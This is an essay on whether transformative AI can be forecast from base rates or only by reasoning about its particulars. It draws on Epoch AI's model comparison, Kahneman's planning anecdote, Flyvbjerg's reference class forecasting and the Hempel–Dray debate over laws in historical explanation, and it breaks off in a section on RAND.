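# Whether transformative AI can be forecast from base rates or only by reasoning about the single case

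## What it means to forecast a technology that has no precedent

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that affects society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. No AI system has had an effect that large yet, and forecasters have two broad ways to estimate when one will. They can look up how often comparable developments happened in the past and how long those took, or they can study what is driving AI in particular, such as growth in computing power and investment, and work out where it leads. Philosophers of history, most notably Carl Hempel and his critics, had a similar debate over whether explaining a past event requires general laws or only the particulars of the case.

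Forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive differ by decades depending on the method. In January 2023 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the pace of AI, compared five forecasting models. It classed the first two in the table below as "inside view", meaning roughly that they start from the particulars of the technology, and the other three as "outside view", meaning that they start from the broad historical record.

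| Model | What it rests on | Chance by 2050 | Chance by 2100 | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | The computing needed to match a brain (or evolution), and when someone could afford it | 47% | 78% | 2052 |
| Whole brain emulation | When scanning, neuroscience, hardware and funding would allow a working copy of a brain | 25% | 88% | 2064 |
| Semi-informative priors | AI research so far, treated as a run of failed attempts | 11% | 20% | after 2100 |
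| Phase transitions | How often the world economy shifted to a much faster mode of growth | 8% | 21% | after 2100 |
| Insights | The past pace of major AI discoveries, continued in a straight line | 8% | 15% | after 3000 |

Epoch AI interpolated some of these figures, and the models do not all forecast quite the same event. The second model forecasts when a brain will be copied, which transformative AI may never require. Even so, someone who trusted the first row in 2023 had reason to plan for transformative AI within a working life, while someone who trusted the third could reasonably leave that planning to later generations. Epoch AI traced most of the gap to the far end of the distributions. The outside-view models put substantial probability on dates centuries away, which in practice covers futures where AI needs several unforeseen breakthroughs. The inside-view models extrapolate from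 inputs that researchers already understand.

After three years of rapid progress in AI, forecasters still disagree about when transformative AI will arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May of that year. The median expert put an 80% chance on artificial general intelligence (AGI) before 2100 and, if it comes, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate probability forecasts on mostly short-range political and economic questions, gave 2047. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) put the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028 at between 35% and 65% in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The six months between the two sets of forecasts and the different wording of the questions explain some of the gap of about twenty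 years.

### What the forecasts are forecasts of

The term "transformative AI" comes from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it roughly as AI that brings on a transition comparable to or bigger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. A more detailed version lists three ways AI could meet the definition. It could do everything human scientists do in developing another technology that then transforms the world. It could do, at about the cost of a human worker, the work that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of its wages. Or a technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could become the main driver of the change. A system can meet the definition and still lack many human abilities. Open Philanthropy later found that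 most people who came across the definition misunderstood it, and put some of the blame on talk of a "4th industrial revolution", which sounds like the same idea.

AGI is defined by what a machine can do rather than by its effects. It roughly means AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, but more precise definitions differ. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) sets the standard at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, measured from 0% to 100% with the kinds of test that psychologists give to people. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AGI defined as a product on sale that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times what the human labour would cost. A system could meet the first standard years before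 it met the second. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) reviews a range of such definitions and rejects them as inconsistent or unachievable, partly because it considers human cognition not very general. Two forecasts of "AGI" can therefore differ by years even when the forecasters agree about the future, so a date is hard to interpret without its definition.

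### A textbook and a tram line

The founding story for forecasting from past cases is the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's account of his own mistake. In the 1970s he assembled a team in Israel to write a high-school curriculum and textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year of Friday meetings, they had a detailed outline, a couple of chapters and a few trial lessons. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman recalls asking everyone to write down privately how long a finished draft would take. The answers clustered around two years, ranging from one and a half to two and a half.

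Then he asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, about other teams that had started from scratch. Fox could think of quite a few, about 40% of which had never finished. He recalled that the rest had taken between seven and ten years. Fox rated this team slightly below average, though minutes earlier his own estimate had been as optimistic as anyone's.

The team debated this for a few minutes, carried on, and finished the textbook eight years later. By then Kahneman had left the country and the ministry had lost its enthusiasm, and nobody ever used it.

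Fox's other teams were a *reference class*, the set of past cases that a forecaster groups with the current one. The 40% was a *base rate*, the frequency of an outcome in that class. *Base-rate forecasting* predicts a case from the record of its class. The estimates on the slips of paper came from *unique-case reasoning*, which predicts a case from its own particulars and causes. The team multiplied the number of chapters it planned to write by the time it had spent on each of the first two.

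Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's figures, which Fox gave from memory, "surely a fluke", and does not treat the eight years as proof. He relies instead on an argument about why plans run late. The team wrote the first chapters, which were the easy ones, when its commitment was probably at its peak. Divorces, illnesses and trouble with the bureaucracy followed, and nobody could have put them in a schedule. Each was unlikely, but a project can stall in a great many unlikely ways, and the record of past projects already includes their combined effect. Kahneman tells forecasters to begin with the base rate and then adjust it for what they know about the case. In his example, a guess at the height of a woman in New York starts from the average for the city's women and goes up on the news that her son plays centre for his school's basketball team.

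*Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), by Kahneman and the economist Dan Lovallo, is the standard statement of the two approaches. The inside view bases a prediction on plans and scenarios. The outside view ignores the project's details, does not try to foresee how it will unfold, and uses the statistics of cases that resemble it in the relevant respects. The paper also reported that decision makers have a strong tendency "to consider problems as unique". Base-rate forecasters can therefore answer anyone who calls AI a special case by pointing out that nearly every project looks like one to the people working on it. In the 1993 telling, which the forum post *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* reproduces, the members of the textbook team were experts in this very subject, and none of them disputed that Fox's statistics were relevant, yet they stopped mentioning them. Kahneman and Lovallo's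 explanation was that deliberately ignoring what makes a problem unique "can appear irresponsible". A commenter on the blog Overcoming Bias applied this remark to judges, who feel a strong pull to decide each case on its own facts.

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the idea into a routine that a government office can follow. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, gives it three steps:

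1. Choose a reference class of past projects, broad enough for statistics and narrow enough that its members really are comparable with the new one.
2. Establish how outcomes were distributed across that class, using credible data on enough projects.
3. Place the new project in that distribution.

For Britain's Department for Transport, Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi collected the cost records of 172 road projects, 46 rail projects and 34 bridges and tunnels. Half of the rail projects overran their budgets by more than 40%, and a fifth by more than 57%. The first practical use came in October 2004, on a planned tram line in Edinburgh. Its promoter had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added £64 million, or 25%, for contingencies and optimism, which made roughly £320 million. The engineering firm Ove Arup, reviewing the plan for the Scottish Parliament, applied the rail figures:

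- for a 50% chance of staying within budget, £255 million × 1.40 = £357 million;
- for an 80% chance, £255 million × 1.57 = £400 million.

Arup thought the promoter's cost estimate for the tram looked rigorous, but it was still too low compared with what rail projects end up costing. Arup suspected that its own corrected figures were also too low, because the records of past projects start at the decision to build and the tram had not reached that stage. The details of a project can justify a smaller correction, but only if its managers have evidence that they estimate costs significantly better than the managers of earlier projects in the class did.

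The Edinburgh calculation shows how the method works but does not test it, because in 2006 Flyvbjerg had no final cost to compare it with. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues report in *Reference class forecasting* that adoption has grown in policy and practice, but that questions about the method's validity and limits remain open even in construction, where it is most established.

### When no case has finished

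Fox's textbook projects and Flyvbjerg's railway projects had all ended, and someone could count them, see how each turned out, and measure them all in the same units from about the same starting point. Transformative AI has no such list of past cases.

Flyvbjerg says the outside view helps most with "non-routine" projects, by which he means projects that are new to the people running them. A city building its first tram, for example, can consult the accounts of other cities that have built trams. He concedes that when the technology itself is new, the right reference class is harder to find, and a forecast built on precedent may miss outcomes that lie outside all precedent. Transformative AI would be new in this second sense.

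Base-rate forecasters respond by describing the event more broadly. Karnofsky counts two transitions of the required size in about 10,000 years, one of them within the last 300, and concludes that it would be a mistake to dismiss another as unprecedented. Tom Davidson, who built the semi-informative priors model, starts from the number of years, researchers and computations that have gone into AI without success. Cold Takes' *Where AI Forecasting Stands Today* gives his central estimates as 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. Both approaches are legitimate uses of the historical record, but neither has a reference class comparable to the 46 railways, and the evidence that made the outside view famous came from classes much more like the railways.

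### Two labels, too many meanings

Many people who argue about AI kept using Kahneman's vocabulary after they stopped using his kind of evidence. *Taboo "Outside View"* (Kokotajlo, 2021) opens with a remark someone made to Kokotajlo that, since nobody has ever seen an AGI takeoff, any attempt to understand one must use the outside view. Kokotajlo thought this was backwards, because a long record of past takeoffs is what would make the outside view effective.

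From memory of hundreds of conversations, he listed what people meant by each term. The "outside view" list included reference classes, trend lines, averages of several methods, deference to expert surveys or markets, corrections for bias, gut-feeling priors, and the sense that an idea is too much like science fiction to be true. The "inside view" list included detailed causal models, any model at all, deference to a few trusted people, specialist knowledge, and vivid imagining. Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors model was on both lists. He roughly guessed that only about 20% of the uses of "outside view" involved a reference class. The EA Forum encyclopedia entry *Inside vs. outside view* records that the terms are also used to contrast a person's own opinion with one that takes other people's into account, and a first-person perspective with a third-person one.

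Kokotajlo's main worry was that experiments showing people forecast better when they consult reference classes had lent credibility to other habits that no experiment had examined. Someone who finds AGI implausible can say "on the outside view it's unlikely" and appear to be citing research. Kokotajlo added, crediting Eliezer Yudkowsky, that much supposed reference-class forecasting is really analogy, because it uses a few loosely similar cases where the method needs many close ones. He proposed that forecasters stop using the labels "outside view" and "inside view" and instead name the specific method they used.

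One later reviewer of the post objected that the old terms still mark a real distinction, because "outside" arguments are based on patterns and "inside" arguments on mechanisms, and it helps to know which kind is being made. That seems right, but it doesn't settle how to classify trend extrapolation. Kahneman classified his team's extrapolation from its first two chapters as an inside view. Epoch AI classified the insights model, which also extrapolates from a field's own past, as an outside view. Kokotajlo listed trend extrapolation under the outside view when it was given without an argument for choosing that trend, and under the inside view when it was given with one.

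It is simpler to treat trends as a method of their own, which makes three to compare:

- **Base rates** predict AI from the record of other cases, such as earlier technologies, earlier economic revolutions or earlier research programmes.
- **Mechanism-based models** are unique-case reasoning made explicit. The forecaster states the causes of progress, puts quantities on them and specifies how they are linked, so that a critic can change one number and see the date move.
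- **Trend extrapolation** continues a measured series from AI's own past, such as the length of task a model can finish, without having to explain why the series rises.

The last two often appear together. The original AI Futures Model, a mechanism-based model from the group behind the *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, depended heavily on an estimate of the computing needed for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers. It based that estimate on the trend in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, called this approach serviceable but listed serious weaknesses. Nobody knew what task length would correspond to such an AI, or whether any finite length would, and people who disagreed about how sharply the trend would bend upward could get very different dates from the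 same model.

By November the group was using both methods to forecast the same milestone, the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without it. Simple extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. Lifland and colleagues interpreted new METR estimates to mean that AI was already speeding up AI progress 1.7-fold, and when they kept only the runs of the mechanism-based model that matched this, its median was February 2027. The model's date was earlier partly because it includes the further speed-up as AI takes over more of the research, which a straight-line extrapolation leaves out. When they also required the runs to show a slower pace in May, the model's date moved later again.

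## The dispute over general laws and single events in history

The choice between base rates and unique-case reasoning resembles a distinction nineteenth-century philosophers drew between fields of study. In *Geschichte und Naturwissenschaft* ("History and Natural Science"), his 1894 address on becoming rector of the university in Strasbourg, Wilhelm Windelband contrasted the *nomothetic* method of looking for general laws with the *idiographic* method of studying a single event.

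Another German philosopher, Wilhelm Dilthey, had divided the sciences by subject, into those of mind and those of nature. Windelband divided them by method, so two people can study the same object in different ways. A geologist may want the laws of volcanic eruptions, while a historian wants to know what happened at Pompeii in AD 79. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Wilhelm Windelband*, he considered history a science too, one that captures what is unique.

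This works well enough when historians only describe events. But they also explain why events happened, and it is much less obvious that anyone can do that without a general law.

### A burst radiator

In *The Function of General Laws in History* (1942), the philosopher Carl Hempel argued that nobody can explain a historical event without general laws. He accepted that some historians care mainly about particular events, but denied that this made their explanations different in kind. He held that general laws have "quite analogous functions in history and in the natural sciences".

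His argument starts from the word "cause". On Hempel's account, to say that some events caused another is to say that, according to general laws, events of those kinds regularly go with an event of that other kind. A full explanation of an event of kind E therefore needs four things, in the version that William Dray quotes in *Laws and Explanation in History* (1957):

- statements that certain events, C₁ to Cₙ, occurred at particular times and places;
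- universal hypotheses, or laws, connecting events of those kinds with events of kind E;
- reasonably good evidence for both groups of statements;
- a valid deduction from the two groups together to the statement that E occurred.

Hempel's example was a car radiator that cracks on a cold night. The conditions are that the car stood in the street until morning with its iron radiator full of water and the lid screwed on tight, that the temperature fell from 39°F to 25°F at normal air pressure, and that the bursting pressure of the radiator material is known. The laws are that water freezes below 32°F at normal pressure, that below 39.2°F the pressure of a confined mass of water rises as it cools, and that the pressure rises again when the water freezes. Another law gives the size of the pressure increase. Anyone who knows these conditions and laws can deduce that the radiator cracked.

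Hempel's *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965) gives a clearer reason for insisting on the laws, using an example from the philosopher John Dewey. While washing up, Dewey set hot tumblers upside down on a plate and saw soap bubbles come out from under the rims, grow, and then shrink. The glass had warmed the air trapped inside, which expanded and later cooled. Hempel argued that without the gas laws, the warming would be just one of the many things that happened before the bubbles grew.

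A true generalisation does not always explain the cases it covers. If every member of a school board in 1964 is bald, that does not explain why one member, Harry Smith, is bald, and it gives no reason to think that another man would have been bald if he had been a member. Unlike a law, an accidental pattern of this kind does not support claims about what would have happened.

Hempel gave two reasons why historians hardly ever state a law. Many laws of human behaviour are so familiar that nobody bothers to mention them, and others are hard to word precisely without contradicting some of the evidence. The philosopher Karl Popper, who claimed to have put forward the same theory in 1935, gave the partition of Poland in 1772 as an example. A historian who says that Poland could not resist the combined power of Russia, Prussia and Austria tacitly relies on the law that when two armies are about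 equally well armed and led, and one is vastly larger, the smaller never wins.

Hempel used the term *explanation sketch* for a historian's explanation that indicates the laws and conditions only vaguely. Research has to fill in the sketch, which suggests where to look. In 1965 he compared this with mathematics, where proofs routinely leave out steps but a strict standard of proof still helps to tell a harmless omission from a fatal one. His critics doubted that the absence of laws from history books was an omission.

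### A law with one king in it

Dray tested the theory by trying to write down a missing law. *The Doctrine of Implicit Law*, the second chapter of his book, uses an example from Patrick Gardiner, a British philosopher who largely sided with Hempel. In the example, Louis XIV died unpopular because he pursued policies detrimental to French national interests. The obvious candidate is "Rulers who pursue policies detrimental to their subjects' interests become unpopular." But a historian can reject that law and still hold that Louis's particular policies made him unpopular, because not just any harmful policy would have had this effect.

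The defender of laws could appeal to a more general law. Hempel, for example, explained why farmers left the Dust Bowl for California by saying that populations tend to migrate to regions with better living conditions. Dray replied that the more general such a law is, the harder it is to think of anything it would rule out. The defender could instead claim only that the law usually holds. Dray thought this failed too, because such a law would have "explained" a popular Louis just as well as an unpopular one.

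That last objection goes too far. Hempel later treated statistical explanation as a separate type, and a law that makes unpopularity very probable does not equally support the opposite outcome. Dray has a better case against words like "often" and "sometimes", because a stubborn historian can always fall back on them.

The remaining option is to make the law more specific, which Dray imagined as a long negotiation between a historian and a logician. The historian says that foreign wars, the persecution of religious minorities and a parasitic court made Louis unpopular, so the logician writes a law about rulers whose reigns have all three. The historian objects that people might forgive such a ruler if the policies succeeded, or if they blamed someone else for them. The logician adds that the policies failed and that everyone knew the ruler was responsible. Louis might still have appeased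 his subjects with food and entertainment, so the law must also specify that the ruler did not. Then the historian mentions attacks on the Jansenists, a Catholic movement, and the logician has to replace the name with something general, such as "a religious body".

Dray conceded that as the list grows, a historian who keeps rejecting the law starts to look unreasonable, and that anyone who believes the explanation must also believe that a ruler exactly like Louis, in exactly his circumstances, would become unpopular. But the finished law may well have only one case, so that the only evidence for it is the evidence about Louis, and nobody can test it on another king. Dray called it a principle of inference, borrowing from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who thought of statements of the form "if p then q" as licences to draw conclusions. On this view, the "law" commits the historian to reasoning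 the same way if such a case turns up again.

Dray said that this could easily happen, and probably would in typical historical cases, but not that it must happen every time. The argument is therefore weaker than a proof that history has no laws, but more damaging to Hempel in practice, because Hempel's followers were telling historians to establish the laws behind their explanations by scientific methods. Such research is impossible if the law behind an explanation has only one instance.

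Dray proposed instead that historians trace a continuous series of events leading up to the one they want to explain, so that each step makes sense in light of the one before. Such an account of Louis's unpopularity would follow the wars, persecutions and court spending through his reign until the hostility at his death was no longer puzzling. Michael Oakeshott, an earlier philosopher whom Dray discusses, had similarly wanted historians to give "a full account of change" with no gaps.

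Maurice Mandelbaum (1961) objected in *Historical Explanation* that anyone who follows such a series must already know some general laws. This seems right, because a reader who sees why a costly war would make a king unpopular knows something about people who have to pay for wars. The continuous series replaces one large law with many small generalisations, most of them unstated.

But Hempel's explanation of the cracked radiator works in much the same way. He broke the event into parts and applied a separate law to each, so, as Dray noticed, he didn't need a "law of cracking radiators". A mechanism-based forecast of AI similarly combines separate regularities about computing, investment and research, without needing a law about transformative AI. The dispute is narrower than it first appears. Hempel could give up the single law covering the whole event as long as he could still deduce the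 event from smaller laws, but Dray denied that this was usually possible.

### Premises and justifications

Michael Scriven, an Australian philosopher, accepted that generalisations can justify an explanation but denied that they have to be part of it. Wesley Salmon's history of the debate, *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, illustrates the difference with another burst radiator. Asked why it burst, someone answers that the car stood outside overnight without antifreeze and the temperature fell to 10°F. Hempel would count this as an abbreviated explanation, acceptable because everyone knows the law it omits. Scriven thought it was already complete. If someone doubts it, the speaker can point out that water expands when it freezes, but this would justify the explanation, not complete it.

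Hempel required every explanation to be a valid argument, but he did not require it to list the rules of logic among its premises. Some philosophers took laws of nature to be rules of the same kind. They saw "silver conducts electricity" as an "inference ticket" that entitles its holder to move from "this is silver" to "this will carry a current". In a 1959 essay, *Truisms as the Grounds for Historical Explanations*, Scriven applied this distinction between premises and rules to history, where the justification for an explanation often consists of truisms, which practically everybody already knows.

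Hempel's defenders held to his view. James Leach, in *Historical Explanation and Value-Neutrality*, maintained that an acceptable explanation must include general laws "as essential premises". *Explanations and their Justifications* (1961) argued that Scriven's distinction, so far as it can be drawn, does not count against Hempel's original model. Hempel distinguished what satisfies a listener from what makes an account explanatory. He recalled a newspaper story about a man whose house grew cold whenever he watched television in winter. The set was directly under the thermostat, so its heat caused the thermostat to shut off the heating. Hempel wrote that this account satisfied the man whether or not he knew how a thermostat works, but the television's position explains the cold only because thermostats work as they do.

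Much of this dispute is over whether to classify the generalisation as a premise or a justification. The choice makes little practical difference, because a speaker who cannot produce a generalisation when challenged will struggle to defend the explanation either way. Scriven's more interesting claim was that the justification need not be a generalisation. *On the Confirmation of Explanation in History* (1980), a Cornell dissertation, reports his view that a historian who starts with a set of possible causes can confirm that one of them was the actual cause without formulating or testing any general hypothesis. The dissertation revises his argument but keeps the conclusion that historians can and do confirm explanations in this way.

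Scriven gave the example of an aircraft that releases an atomic bomb over a bridge in wartime. Before the bomb arrives, the underground movement blows up the bridge with 1,000 kilograms of dynamite. Such a bomb always destroys such a bridge, and the bomb did go off, so a covering law seems to explain the destruction, but that explanation is wrong. Scriven concluded that an explanation must fit all the known facts about the event. Hempel thought this far too strict, because nobody expects an explanation of the destruction to account for the size and position of every fragment. His simpler answer was that the bomb explanation is false because there was no bridge left for the pressure wave to hit.

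Hempel's answer is correct, but to know that it applies, someone has to find out what happened at this bridge and in what order, and general information about bombs and bridges can't settle that. Scriven's method still needs general knowledge to supply a list of possible causes. An investigator suspects bombs and dynamite because they are the sort of thing that destroys bridges.

### Whether being unique rules out laws

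Much of the resistance to Hempel drew on an older and simpler argument that laws apply to types of thing and every historical event is unique, so no law can explain a historical event. Idealist philosophers, including Oakeshott, had defended versions of it.

Hempel agreed that every event is unique if described fully enough, but held that it can still be explained. A complete description of the eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 would never end, because it would have to include the path of the lava, its temperature and pressure at every point, what happened to every person and animal, and even the fact that the remains of certain victims are now on display in a museum in Naples. The same is true of the solar eclipse of 20 July 1963, but nobody concludes that astronomers cannot explain why it was visible in Alaska and then in Maine. Hempel argued that anyone who asks for an explanation has to say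 which aspect of the event they want explained, and that other events can share that aspect.

In *The Problem of Uniqueness in History* (1961), Carey Joynt and Nicholas Rescher reached the same conclusion, that every event is unique as an individual but stops being unique once somebody classifies it. Gardiner's example was the Norman Conquest, which happened once, although there have been many invasions. Historians could not even use words like "conquest" and "revolution" if they took absolute uniqueness seriously.

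The argument from uniqueness fails because it would rule out astronomy along with history. The claim that AI has no reference class because nothing else is exactly like it fails for the same reason. AI can belong to the class of new technologies, research programmes, or things that investors have overestimated. But Hempel's reply shows only that such classes always exist, not that any of them is informative, and Dray made this complaint about Gardiner's version. Calling 1066 a conquest is a first step towards bringing it under a law of conquests, but the law still has to be found.

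Dray also defended a weaker and more sensible kind of uniqueness, in which a thing is unusual compared with others of its class. An astronomer explains an eclipse as an instance of its class, but a historian of the French Revolution, Dray wrote, almost always wants to know why it took a different course from the English and Russian revolutions, and a law about revolutions in general could explain only what they had in common.

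Dray admitted that this depends partly on what the historian chooses to ask. Another historian could ask why revolutions happen at all, and would then need a law of revolutions. Dray thought uniqueness in the causes was harder to avoid, because historians discover it rather than choose it. If a set of conditions has never occurred together before, there is no record of what it leads to.

Smaller laws help only up to a point. Even if historians knew reliably that each of Louis's failings (wars, persecution and extravagance) tends to make a ruler unpopular, they would still need a rule for when these tendencies together are enough to do so. Dray thought that no such rule exists in typical cases and that historians use judgement, as when G. M. Trevelyan, writing about the years before the English Civil War, set out to "weigh the prospects of revolt". Gardiner had compared the historian with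 a general sizing up a battlefield, who assesses many considerations together without deducing a conclusion. But he felt that some general statement had to support the historian's "because". Dray attributed this to a prejudice in favour of simple, formal reasoning.

Knowing how each factor usually works does not tell anyone what a new combination of them will do, and this is the part of the singular view that holds up best. Dray also distinguished judgement from vague statistics. A historian might judge the Civil War inevitable without having any law to deduce it from, while someone with a statistical law might deduce only that war was probable in 1641.

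He said much less about how to tell good judgement from bad. When someone challenges the explanation, the historian adds more detail about the case and appeals to the challenger's own sense that unpopularity would follow. That works if the challenger agrees, but two competent historians who weigh the same conditions differently have no further way to settle the disagreement. Hempel's demand for evidence from other cases was at least an attempt to provide one.

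### Laws in the social sciences today

Joynt and Rescher suggested a division of labour that accommodates both sides. Historians use laws that other fields have established, and they produce limited generalisations about patterns confined to a particular period. On this view, these temporary patterns give history its unique character. Philosophers still disagree about whether anything in the social sciences counts as a law.

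John Roberts argues in *There are no Laws of the Social Sciences* that a law has to be more than a true and useful generalisation, and that social science has none. "All seawater is salty" is true and helps to explain what lives in the sea, but it isn't a law, because it depends on conditions on the early Earth that could have been different without breaking any law of nature. His main example from social science is supply and demand. Prices should rise when demand rises and supply stays the same, but they may not if the government controls them, if buyers or sellers don't know what has changed, or if the sellers of medical supplies hold prices down out of humanity during an epidemic. Nobody can complete the list of exceptions, because an enormous variety of physical systems can be markets, including the population of a planet that a comet will hit in a few hours, and no economic description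 is detailed enough to exclude every system in which the rule fails.

Social laws would therefore need a hedge, "unless something interferes", and Roberts argues that no reading of the hedge works:

- If it covers every case in which the expected result fails to happen, the law is empty.
- If it refers to a definite list of exceptions, the law is really a strict one in abbreviated form, and social scientists have no such list.
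- If nobody has any idea what belongs on the list, the law states nothing.
- If it covers any failure that has an identifiable cause, it is a law that every spherical object is ferromagnetic unless something interferes, since there is always some feature of a non-magnetic ball's molecular structure that explains why it isn't.

The philosopher Marc Lange offers a more promising reading, in which experts recognise an interference when they see one, even though they could never list them all. For example, a physicist knows that a heated metal bar may not expand as predicted if someone is hammering on its ends. Roberts does not dispute this for physics but doubts that it applies to systems as complicated as societies.

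Harold Kincaid takes the opposite side in a companion chapter. Gerhard Schurz tried to save Hempel's model from the objection that history has no strict laws by proposing "normic" laws, which state what normally happens. In *Can Normic Laws Save Hempel's Model of Historical Explanation?* (2019), Gunnar Schumann rejects the proposal, partly because he thinks Schurz misread Dray as holding a similar view.

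The answer matters less now than it did for Hempel, because philosophers have developed several accounts of explanation that do not require laws. Roberts mentions Salmon's account, in which explaining an event means locating it in a network of causal processes. Philip Kitcher holds that explaining means bringing many phenomena under a few patterns of argument, and Bas van Fraassen ties explanation to its practical context. Roberts concludes that discovering laws was a bad test of whether a field is a science, not that the social sciences are unscientific.

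Nor does he think prediction obviously needs laws. It needs reliable information about regularities, causal mechanisms or statistical distributions, none of which has to be a law. The rail overruns Flyvbjerg collected are one such distribution. Roberts sets aside figures such as the share of American adults who smoke, because they describe local conditions produced by many contingent causes. Flyvbjerg's figures also describe such conditions, and could change if governments planned or paid for railways differently.

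## From explaining the past to predicting the future

Hempel intended his theory of explanation to cover prediction as well. In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948), he and Paul Oppenheim held that explanations and predictions have the same logical form, because both deduce an event from general laws and particular conditions. They differ only in whether the event has already happened when someone supplies the laws and conditions.

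One of their examples was a thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops briefly before it rises, because the glass warms first and expands, which leaves more room inside. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands more than glass does. Anyone who knew this beforehand could have predicted the dip.

Philosophers came to call this the *symmetry thesis*. If it is true, the dispute about history applies directly to AI, because a forecast needs general laws just as an explanation does. A forecaster without them can offer at most a sketch of a forecast. If the thesis is false, a theory of how to explain the French Revolution may have little bearing on how to forecast AI.

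Hempel and Oppenheim applied the thesis strictly. They counted "the car overturned because a tyre burst at high speed" as an incomplete explanation, because nobody could have predicted the accident from that alone. They wrote that explanation gets its importance from its power to predict. Douglas points out in *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation* that Hempel cut this passage when he reprinted the paper in 1965.

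By then Hempel had split the thesis into two claims. He defended the first, that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction, but left open the second, that every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation. Reasoning about the single case depends on something like the first claim, because a forecaster who studies what is driving AI hopes to predict transformative AI from the causes that would later explain it. Base rates raise the question of whether the second is true, since a forecaster can use them to predict an outcome without giving any reason for it.

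### Syphilis and the Irish sweepstakes

Scriven attacked the claim about explanations with the example of paresis, a brain disease that some people develop long after catching syphilis. Syphilis is its only cause, so a doctor can explain a case of paresis by pointing to the earlier infection. But only a small percentage of people with syphilis ever develop paresis, so a doctor who knows only that a patient has syphilis should predict that the patient will not develop it.

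Hempel denied that syphilis explains paresis by itself. He pointed out that only people with tickets can win the Irish sweepstakes, yet nobody would explain a man's win by saying that he had bought a ticket. The comparison isn't quite fair, because syphilis damages the brain, whereas a ticket has no influence on the draw.

Hempel had a better answer in a parallel case. Strong ultraviolet light gives some people skin cancer and leaves others unharmed. Suppose some people are sensitive to radiation, but nobody can test for this in advance. If a heavily exposed patient develops cancer, the cancer is evidence that the patient was sensitive, and exposure and sensitivity together explain it. Hempel called such explanations *self-evidencing*, because the event supplies part of the evidence for its own explanation. He did not consider them circular, since nobody is using the explanation to prove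 that the patient has cancer. With a test for sensitivity, doctors could also predict the cancer.

In another of Scriven's examples, investigators can rule out excessive load and external damage and so work out that metal fatigue brought down a bridge, but only the collapse shows that the fatigue was severe enough to do so. Hempel accepted this, but replied that his thesis concerned only what someone could have predicted if they had known all the relevant facts in time.

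That reply saves the thesis but makes it much less useful to forecasters, who lack those facts. If AI transforms the economy by 2060, historians could explain the change by the growth in computing power, and the change itself would be their evidence that the growth was enough. Forecasters today can also measure the growth, but they have to estimate how much would be enough, and the biological anchors model depends on such an estimate.

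Stephen Toulmin, a British philosopher, objected that Darwin's theory explains the origin of species, yet no scientist has ever used it to predict a new one. Hempel answered that people overestimate how much the theory explains. The story of evolution includes the dinosaurs' appearance and extinction but doesn't explain either. To explain the extinction, biologists would need detailed hypotheses about the dinosaurs' environment and competitors, and with those they could have estimated its probability in advance. A detailed scenario of how AI will develop has the same weakness if it lists the stages without explaining why each would lead to the next.

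Other philosophers found more counterexamples. Norwood Russell Hanson argued that quantum mechanics explains single events that, according to the theory, nobody could have predicted. Douglas reports that most philosophers had abandoned the symmetry thesis by the late 1960s.

### What the gunners knew

Predictions that explain nothing are easier to find. Koplik spots, small white spots inside the cheeks, are an early sign of measles. They are a good reason to expect a fever, but they don't cause it. Hempel replied that the rule linking the spots to measles might have exceptions, in which case it isn't a law and the example doesn't count against his view. Coins gave him more trouble, because a long record of tosses is a good basis for predicting the share of heads in the next thousand but doesn't explain why the coin lands as it does.

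His discussion of Galileo contains an even better example, although he used it for another purpose. Gunners had told Galileo that a cannon shoots farthest at an elevation of 45 degrees. They knew this from experience, and it was all they needed to get the greatest range. Galileo's theory of projectiles explained why. It also implied that shots at equal angles above and below 45 degrees travel equally far, which Galileo noted that perhaps nobody had ever observed.

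The gunners were doing something close to base-rate forecasting. Seymour Fox likewise could warn Kahneman's team without knowing why other curriculum teams had taken seven to ten years. A record of past cases can support a prediction without any explanation if the new case is enough like the old ones. An explanation becomes more valuable when the new case is unlike those in the record.

Douglas uses this advantage to argue for a weaker link between explanation and prediction. In her view, an explanation need not have made the event it explains predictable, but it should help people make new predictions, which then test it. She contrasts scientific explanations with Kipling's tale of how the leopard got its spots, which doesn't help anyone predict which animal will get spots next. She also cites J. D. Trout's argument that a feeling of understanding is a poor guide to whether an explanation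 is right, because hindsight and overconfidence can produce the same feeling.

Douglas's standard suits AI forecasting better than Hempel's. Nobody can check a mechanism-based model against the arrival of transformative AI in time for the result to be useful, but a good model should also make checkable predictions about the next year or two. An account that fits past AI progress but predicts nothing about next year deserves little trust, even if it feels convincing.

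### Expert judgement at RAND

Olaf Helmer, one of the philosophers who rejected the symmetry thesis, became close friends with Hempel when they were students in Berlin. Both later emigrated to the United States, and in the 1940s they worked with Oppenheim on how to measure the support that evidence gives to a theory. In 1946 Helmer joined the RAND Corporation, a new think tank that kept wartime scientific expertise available to the US Air Force.

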